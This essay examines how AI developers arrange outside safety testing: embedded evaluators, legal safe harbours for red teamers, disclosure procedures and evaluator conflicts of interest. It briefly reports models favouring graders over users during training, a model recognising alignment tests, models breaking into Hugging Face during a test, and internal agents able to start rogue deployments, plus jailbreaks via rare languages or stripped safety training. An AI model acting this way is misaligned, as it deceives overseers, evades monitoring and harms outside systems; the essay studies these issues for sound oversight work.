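Apollo Research argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model miss faults that arise earlier. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and the developer's internal use of its models, since a different kind of fault can go unnoticed at each stage.

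In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research showed that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A tester who receives only the finished model may notice this tendency but cannot tell when it began or which rewards encouraged it. With checkpoints and training records, the tester can investigate both.

Another weakness of testing the final version is that the model may recognise the test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, showing little sign of deliberate underperformance. However, Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it knew its alignment was being tested in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. A model that recognises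 a test might behave differently when it believes no one is testing it, and OpenAI accepts that the finding complicates an otherwise reassuring result.

Evidence from ordinary internal use is valuable for that reason, and also because harm can occur before a release. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests. A check just before a public launch could not have prevented that kind of harm.

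Apollo will therefore assess four claims, which together amount to an argument that OpenAI's models are not secretly working against it:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The fourth claim supports the third, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors could not have noticed an attempt. If Apollo finds that such reasoning can escape detection, OpenAI will have less reason to trust that record.

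There is a good case for testing the final version as well. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early snapshots can be unrepresentative, so the final version may lack faults found in a snapshot or have faults that the snapshot did not.

Apollo's argument partly supports in-house testing, because a developer's own staff are present throughout training and can change safety measures before release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* also describes this advantage. But the argument is about when testers should have access, so it counts against any developer that gives outside testers access only for the last two weeks.

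### Is this the access that Altman promised?

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR wrote in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot "appears much more restrictive". Transluce, one of the pilot's four participants, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

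According to the text that Head Topics reposted under the same title, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show an evaluator what staff tell one another about a risk before anyone writes a formal document.

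OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones is critical of OpenAI and has a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation has sued the company.

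OpenAI has replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, lead author of its paper on external red teaming, now heads its work on frontier assurances. She told NPR that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

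This is a fair defence of starting small. An assessor examining OpenAI's alignment tests may learn more from thousands of transcripts than from general access to the office network. It is a much weaker defence against the charge of a broken promise, because Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and still gave METR's team broader access a month earlier.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because no one forced OpenAI to run it and the partners are credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that commitment. He hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards the access Altman promised.

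### Who may speak to the evaluators?

OpenAI also selects the staff with whom Apollo can speak, and it can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, Mother Jones reports. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who believes that a manager ignored a warning may therefore hesitate to approach the team.

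OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list and can request a statement from the company about things they learn informally. Both measures would help an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but they do little to reveal problems the assessor doesn't know exist. Von Arx values interviews with employees because they reveal these blind spots.

A developer has a stronger reason to approve the evaluators themselves, because they will use its unreleased models. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI reviews each member of the embedded team and may screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes over access beyond its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, that committee belongs to the same organisation whose decision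 it would review.

### Can six people assess a whole company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's six independent researchers are too few. He told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access brings "employee-level volume". He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up, because they must read internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. He also argued that Anthropic's comparison with banking weakens its case, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six researchers than none.

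An earlier investigation supports his concern about volume. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or left out key details.

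The best reply is that a small team can find something important without reading everything. For one of its November reports, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company had supplied over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. Outsiders who had only the public report could not have compared it with the internal data.

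If METR's six-person team finds no serious fault at Anthropic, readers will need to know which records and systems it had time to examine, because the team can vouch only for those. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds embedded staff as its models become more capable. Anthropic and Accenture have announced that they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

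## The case for open testing with legal protection

Embedded and contracted evaluators can test only what a developer agrees to show them. Some researchers therefore want anyone to be able to attack a released AI system and report what they find, without an invitation or contract. The developer would promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they acted in good faith.

Advocates of open testing mainly argue that it covers more than a company's own testers can. In his 2025 talk, Longpre estimated that about a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in dozens of languages, and he doubted that any company's testers speak all of them fluently. Open testing could also bring in doctors, lawyers and journalists. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many faults that outsiders found after release. Some researchers got past a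 model's defences by writing in less common languages, and others used developers' own customisation services to remove safety training without being detected.

### What the terms of service forbid

Users of commercial chatbots accept terms of service, including a usage policy that lists forbidden requests. A red teamer has to make such requests to find out whether the model refuses them. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of this research. A developer could close a researcher's account or take legal action. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies.

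*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. It concludes that research on breaking a model's guardrails would violate the terms even if its purpose was red teaming. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

Longpre and colleagues know of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its product had a "visual plagiarism problem", and gave no warning or reason. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues withhold details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check them.

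There is less evidence that fear of punishment prevents research. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they admit that this sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether. They report that researchers may choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images. At a workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). His remark suggests that advocates had few examples.

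### The legal and the technical safe harbour

Suppose a student with an ordinary account tries the 20 prompts from the invented exercise, 10 times each, and gets the same 10 forbidden answers. The student has broken the usage policy, and the developer might also have a claim under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is complicated, which gives a cautious student a reason to stop.

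Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour in which the developer would treat the student's research as authorised, waive the terms that conflict with it and promise not to sue. If someone else sued, the developer would make it known that the student had acted in good faith. In return, the student would have to report faults promptly, stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

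This promise would not protect the student from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But Geiger told the workshop that the law needs to explicitly cover research on other AI faults, such as bias and harmful answers.

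Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the developer must not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. Otherwise, the developer could withdraw its promise of legal protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

Even if the developer will not sue, the student can still lose the account. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. This is harder to arrange because the student's prompts may look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a developer could suspend accounts as it does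 now but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

Advance approval would bring back some of the selection that open testing is meant to avoid. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would be severely limited if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics. Neither safe harbour would give the student access to unreleased models or internal records.

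### What developers have adopted

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. OpenAI had already read a draft of the proposal and extended its existing promise to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In February 2025 several of the same researchers wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

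OpenAI has come closest to the legal half of the proposal. It offers a safe harbour for "model issues research" in its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform where companies reward people who report faults, and these rules override its other agreements where the two conflict. Davidson and colleagues' conclusion about guardrail research therefore seems too broad for OpenAI, at least for researchers who follow the Bugcrowd rules. However, those researchers must keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorises their release. OpenAI aims to give authorisation within 90 days, whereas the 2024 proposal would let researchers publish on an agreed date whether or not the company was ready.

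In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic also promises not to sue researchers, but only if they acted in good faith in its "sole determination". The company excludes red teaming of its models from the policy, although it welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. A researcher who sends such a report cannot tell from the policy whether the promise applies. Under its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic still made the final decision on good faith and still excluded jailbreaks.

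In January 2026 the security company HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other firms, tried to standardise such promises by publishing a model safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing, grants limited exemptions from its terms and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne sells testing services, so it has an interest in promoting the idea, and its announcement did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour. For its older safe harbour for software research, HackerOne advises companies and researchers to settle disagreements about good faith by looking to common practice among security researchers. That is closer to the 2024 proposal than letting the company decide at its sole discretion, as Anthropic does.

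The largest rewards for jailbreaks are in programmes that select their participants. OpenAI pays $50,000 through a private programme for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. Anthropic pays accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and decides by its own criteria which jailbreaks qualify. Both programmes encourage serious attacks, but they count as second-party testing because the developer selects the testers.

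### How coordinated disclosure works

A safe harbour normally requires the finder to follow coordinated disclosure, a procedure from software security for telling a company about a fault before telling the public. It has four steps:

1. The finder reports the fault with enough detail for the company to reproduce it.
2. The company acknowledges the report, which Anthropic promises to do within three business days, and checks whether the fault is real.
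3. The company works on a repair while the finder keeps the details confidential, usually for 90 days.
4. The finder publishes, ideally at a time that both sides have agreed.

The time limit gives the company a reason to act. OpenAI, for example, did not change ChatGPT in response to Nasr's attack until the researchers had published. If publication had needed OpenAI's permission, the change might have come later.

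This procedure works badly for faults in AI models, partly because they appear only some of the time. If a prompt obtains a forbidden answer on 5% of attempts, an employee who tries it 10 times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing one, and may reject a correct report. The employee would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Companies can avoid investigating chance results by requiring reported attacks to succeed at a minimum rate. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty to the public in March 2026 that accepts reports of attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious faults. An attack that works one time in ten would still take over about 100 agents if a criminal tried it on 1,000.

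Reported flaws can also be hard to fix. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its main bug bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Chowdhury said at the workshop that it is hard to identify how an AI system causes a harm, and therefore hard to correct it. Companies also lack a shared way to decide which reports to address first. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic has said that there is no common standard for describing a jailbreak's severity.

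One fault may also affect models from several developers. Anthropic asks whoever finds such a fault to report it separately to each company affected. If one developer needs two weeks to repair it and another needs six months, publishing after the first repair leaves the second developer's users exposed. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that it is unclear whom a finder should notify when other businesses have built products on the same model.

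Longpre said people who find a fault tend to keep quiet, email one company or post about it on social media. He and his colleagues planned a single reporting form that could be sent to every affected developer, and to the suppliers of training data if the fault lay in the data.

Researchers disagree on whether AI needs its own disclosure system. Sinha and colleagues want to adapt the existing one, because attackers will use the easiest weakness, whether in the model or in the software around it. They would allow more time before publication, and where nobody can fully fix a general kind of attack, they would record it separately from each specific version. They note that some ordinary weaknesses, such as the Spectre flaws in computer processors, have no general fix either. Supporters of a separate system think rules made for software would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Avijit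 Ghosh of Hugging Face has proposed one such system, with automated checks of reports and a process for settling disputes.

Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop that secure software development would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Her estimate supports keeping the existing procedure for that half. The case for new rules is stronger for jailbreaks and harmful answers, where developers and finders may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

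### Public red-team events

*Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming, in which members of the public test systems under controlled conditions, as a complement to expert work. It suggests that participants could build on one another's discoveries.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three events from late 2024. Chowdhury co-wrote the paper, and her organisation, Humane Intelligence, helped to run all three events. One was for a trial programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models online, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers.

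The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at the security conference CAMLIS. Two teams attacked office software that four model owners had submitted, looking for six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's list of risks was a useful guide for red teams. The organisers ran the third event with Singapore's media regulator, covering bias in nine countries and languages. It provided data for new benchmarks and pointed to problems that Singapore's government is now pursuing.

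Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public testing events produce meaningful results and could work in many countries. But their short paper gives no attack success rates, so readers cannot compare the public's findings with those of a developer's own team. It also reports no repairs, and the Singapore benchmarks, though useful, do not show that anyone corrected a model.

Judges at the 2023 DEF CON contest accepted about half of the submissions, which is evidence that a crowd can find faults. It is much less clear whether developers repaired them, and this was often unclear in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed too.

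These events are also only partly open. The owners of the systems at CAMLIS had applied to take part, and the organisers chose the subjects for testing. The events support the argument that a larger and more varied group of people should test AI systems, but they provide little evidence of how developers treat people who test their systems uninvited.

### What open testers miss

Open testers can attack only what the public can use. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in an internal test, so a safe harbour would not have helped an outsider find the fault beforehand. Even with a released product, outsiders may not know whether the model refused a request or a separate filter stopped it, and the developer may change the model before they can repeat a test. Longpre and colleagues accept that rigorous research needs deeper access than most commercial products allow.

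Another objection is that an open invitation may bring developers more weak reports than they can handle. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every software vulnerability and may close false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. In May 2026 it also warned that it would probably treat new ways around the permission checks in Claude Code, its coding agent, as duplicates while it prepared a broader fix. These rules suggest that weak and repeated reports are a burden, but they do not show how large it is.

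Developers can manage open reporting for ordinary software. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. No comparable record exists for its safety bounty, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* includes the complaint that outsiders cannot see which reports OpenAI accepted or why. In any case, a company can promise not to sue researchers without promising to pay them or investigate every report. The risk of receiving too many reports is therefore a better argument against generous public bounties than against legal protection.

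Criminals might also pretend to be researchers. This is a small problem for the legal safe harbour, because a court can later examine what someone did and refuse protection to anyone who broke the rules. It is more serious for the technical safe harbour, because a company that waits for a full review before closing an account may let a criminal keep using it.

Longpre and other supporters reply that open testing is meant to complement the work of employees and contracted evaluators. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI also told the 2024 workshop that the company needs invited red teamers, specialist assessors and independent researchers. This answers the objection about access well, as long as nobody treats open testing as a substitute for examining a model before release.

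Open testing also avoids a problem Bak-Coleman identified in paid evaluation, where evaluators may soften a report so that the developer will invite them back. Open testers don't need an invitation, so they have no such reason to hold back unless the developer can close their accounts over an unwelcome report.

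## Whether testers chosen and paid by the developer report less

Testers who work by arrangement with a developer can depend on it in four ways. The developer may pay them, choose them over other testers, and decide whether they see its next model. Their staff may also own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to work there. Critics often treat these ties as a single conflict of interest, but fixing one can leave the others in place. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations but acknowledges that its need for good relations with AI companies affected an assessment it made in 2026.

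A dependent tester might find fewer faults, or might find just as many and publish fewer. Neither requires anyone to lie.

### How honest testers can report less

Payment affects how long and how thoroughly a tester looks for faults. An evaluator that depends on fees must win contracts, and a short test is easier to sell than a long one. Its report may be accurate and still miss faults that would have taken another month to find. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that an assessor may rely on regular contracts from a single company. The assessor's staff then know that one harsh report could cost them much of their income, and they may unknowingly judge close cases in the company's favour.

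A developer's choice of testers can distort the published record even if it doesn't affect any tester's judgement. Suppose three teams each try 20 prompts on the chatbot from the invented exercise. Because they differ in skill and in what they count as harmful, they report 4, 8 and 12 successful prompts, all honestly. If the developer hires only the team that reports 4, the public learns of half as many faults as the average of 8. The developer may have picked that team simply because it was quick and easy to work with. Over several releases, the stricter teams would get less work.

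Unpaid testers are also under pressure, because they need access to models and a developer can usually refuse it next time without giving a reason. An evaluator that expects the next model to be more dangerous may decide that a minor criticism of this one isn't worth a quarrel. It could defend each omission, but all of them would favour the developer.

Assessors can also have personal ties to developers through jobs and shares. Koivula and Tlaie expect some skilled assessors to come from AI companies, where employees usually cannot sell their shares until after a certain period. An assessor who still holds such shares may lose money if an unfavorable report delays a release. Others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Former employees may share a developer's assumptions about which risks matter, and so never test for other risks.

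An evaluator's owners can have a similar interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The price shows how much an evaluator's owners might gain from a developer's goodwill.

Evaluators also have a reason to report faults, because one that clears a model just before a public disaster will struggle to persuade anyone to trust its next report. That reason is stronger for serious faults that are likely to come to light than for small or hidden ones.

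### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

These mechanisms are plausible, but the best causal evidence on whether they matter in practice comes from outside AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

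The system already had rules against cheating. Auditors needed scientific or engineering degrees, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

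The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
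4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

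Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The four changes together reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Under the new system, reported readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the colleges' measurements, which closed at least half the gap.

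A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations, at the factories with the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the researchers found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one. This helps rule out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest people. Earlier work by Max Bazerman and colleagues had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, different incentives were enough to change what the same firms reported.

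The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy in the second year had its own effect. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, since repeat measurements do little good if a reputation for leniency still wins customers, and assigning auditors at random is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

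### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries. A factory's emissions have a legal limit, and a second inspector can measure them with the same instrument, whereas AI developers and red teamers often disagree about what counts as a fault. Many auditors in Gujarat also evidently sold readings they had not taken, while the main worry about AI evaluators is that they leave out findings. The 29% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate the size of any bias in AI testing.

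Some AI evaluators publish under their own names for readers who will criticise their methods. That should make them more careful than Gujarat's auditors, who wrote for a regulator that gave most reports only a cursory look. But AI companies have more power over evaluators than Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, while an AI company that dislikes every available evaluator can generally do without one.

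The study is most useful as evidence about remedies. Gujarat already required auditors to hold certificates, limited their workload, rotated them and threatened to strike them off, but they still misreported on a large scale while the factories chose and paid them.

Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, also suggests that bias grows with the money at stake. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose. Koivula and Tlaie add the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The case shows that even a large, established auditor can give in to such pressure, though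 not how often this happens.

### METR's account of its own incentives

In AI, the most direct evidence comes from an evaluator's description of itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored the models.

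The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. But METR also writes that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It gives several examples:

- Until a company had approved the use of its unpublished information, it could withdraw from the pilot without the public finding out.
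- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting when a company wanted to remove information from the report.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

The option to withdraw silently is the most serious of these, because it could keep a company out of the report entirely. If a fifth developer had joined the pilot and withdrawn after seeing worrying results, the public would have read the same report about the other four. The industry would then look safer than it would if all the assessments were included, even if METR had described the remaining companies honestly.

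The omitted claims are harder to judge, because a good editor would remove a weak and marginal claim from any report. METR's practice would be a problem mainly if it kept equally weak claims that flattered a company. The decision to avoid comparisons has a clearer drawback, since a customer or regulator might well want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents best. A company near the bottom would resent such a finding.

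METR stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. It found that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. So METR's dependence on access did not prevent it from publishing a serious warning. Its admission is good evidence that this dependence affected its choices, since it had little to gain by making that up, but the admission doesn't show how much stronger the report would otherwise have been.

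### How METR pays for its work

METR's case is especially informative because it has removed most of its financial ties to developers. It is funded by donations and a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does use significant free computing credits from developers for its evaluations and research. If an evaluator with this funding still feels pressure to keep developers happy, a ban on payment alone will not make evaluators independent.

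METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. According to The Straits Times, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The rule against donations from employees addresses only part of that complaint, since it doesn't cover investors or personal friendships.

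Donors can also create bias. Those who fund METR because they fear that humanity could lose control of AI may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one. This gives METR some reason to overstate risks, although it also has some reason to spare the companies. The two pressures need not cancel out, because the pressure from donors affects which subjects METR studies, while the pressure to spare companies affects what it publishes about a particular developer.

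### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Accenture's position is almost the reverse of METR's. It is a large consulting firm with many other clients, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main customer. But it does far more business with the company it will evaluate.

In December 2025, nine months before Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, the two companies set up a joint business group to help other firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code by September 2026.

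Accenture has a reason to hope for good results that has little to do with its fee, because its consultants would have a harder time recommending Claude to clients if its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, might still do rigorous work, particularly if Accenture keeps it separate from the staff who sell Claude. Financial regulation has dealt with this kind of problem more directly. After Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services that auditors may offer to the companies they audit.

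The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic itself would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, citing a policy framework the company published in June. Its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much its Claude business matters to it. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing what it pays Accenture for evaluation and what the two companies earn from their other work together.

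### The missing comparison

None of this shows that Accenture will report fewer faults than an unpaid team. No published controlled study appears to have compared AI red teams that a developer pays or chooses with teams it neither pays nor chooses. The evidence from AI consists of evaluators' own accounts, the terms of their agreements and individual reports, some of which have embarrassed the developers.

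Existing reports cannot easily show whether testers chosen and paid by the developer report less. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer and the other three without any company's involvement. Those three all concern models from DeepSeek or Qwen, while the partnerships mostly involved Anthropic and OpenAI, so any difference in tone between the two groups could come from the models, the amount of access or the date. METR took no payment for any of the 15, so the list cannot be used to measure the effect of fees.

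The claim that testers report less when the company being tested chooses and pays them is well supported in some other industries, and plausible but unproven in AI. Readers have good reason to want safeguards against this bias, but not to assume that a particular report is biased.

### Who should appoint testers, and who should pay?

The remedies differ mainly in who appoints the tester and who pays. The table compares them with the Gujarat experiment.

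| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Ties that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as with Accenture | Developer | Developer | All four |
| Evaluator funded by donors, such as METR | Developer agrees to give access | Donors | Selection, access, staff |
| Licensed auditor | Developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | All four, within the licence's rules |
| Pooled fund, as Koivula and Tlaie propose | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Access, staff |
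| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Access if it is voluntary, staff |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Staff |

Koivula and Tlaie have the most developed proposal for a pooled fund. It was inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection associations, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025, that came to about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies, roughly what a big American company pays its financial auditors.

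Developers would probably find it harder to give up their choice of evaluator than to fund the evaluation. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year, which is at least four times the contribution Koivula and Tlaie suggested for a single company.

A pooled fund would also need protection from the companies that finance it. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring together the first contributors, but they want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They would also give assessors a protected way to report interference and punish companies that retaliate. Without these safeguards, developers might still influence who qualifies as an evaluator, even if they could no longer choose a particular one. Evaluators paid by the fund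 also could not test a model that a developer refused to hand over, so the fund would work best alongside a legal duty to give access.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period. Rotation limits how close an assessor can become to one client, but Gujarat's auditors already had to rotate after three years. An audit firm that expects to lose one factory still has a reason to build a reputation for leniency that will attract the next. Rotation would work better under a pooled fund, where leniency would not help an assessor win its next assignment.

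Government testers aren't paid by the developer, and their employer doesn't depend on its business. But governments have interests too, and they may need one another's permission to test models, so a tester that is independent of the developer can still be unable to do its job. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the UK AI Security Institute only about a month after the White House accord of September 2026. Lifting the block allowed the institute to get early access for safety tests.

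The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. His warning applies to a single government institute or a dominant fund as well as to a small group of evaluators that the developers like. Paying several evaluators from one pool would reduce the danger, especially if they sometimes tested the same model.

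Licensing is more familiar because accounting already uses it. A public body would license auditors, investigate complaints and withdraw licences. It could set minimum skills and forbid auditors to own shares in their clients. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research hopes that AI evaluation will model itself on larger, well-established industries. That would bring more rigour, but Duflo and colleagues point out that in many of those industries the client still chooses and pays the auditor. In 2013, they knew of no reform in force that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Even Sarbanes-Oxley, which put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body, did not require them to rotate, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued for it.

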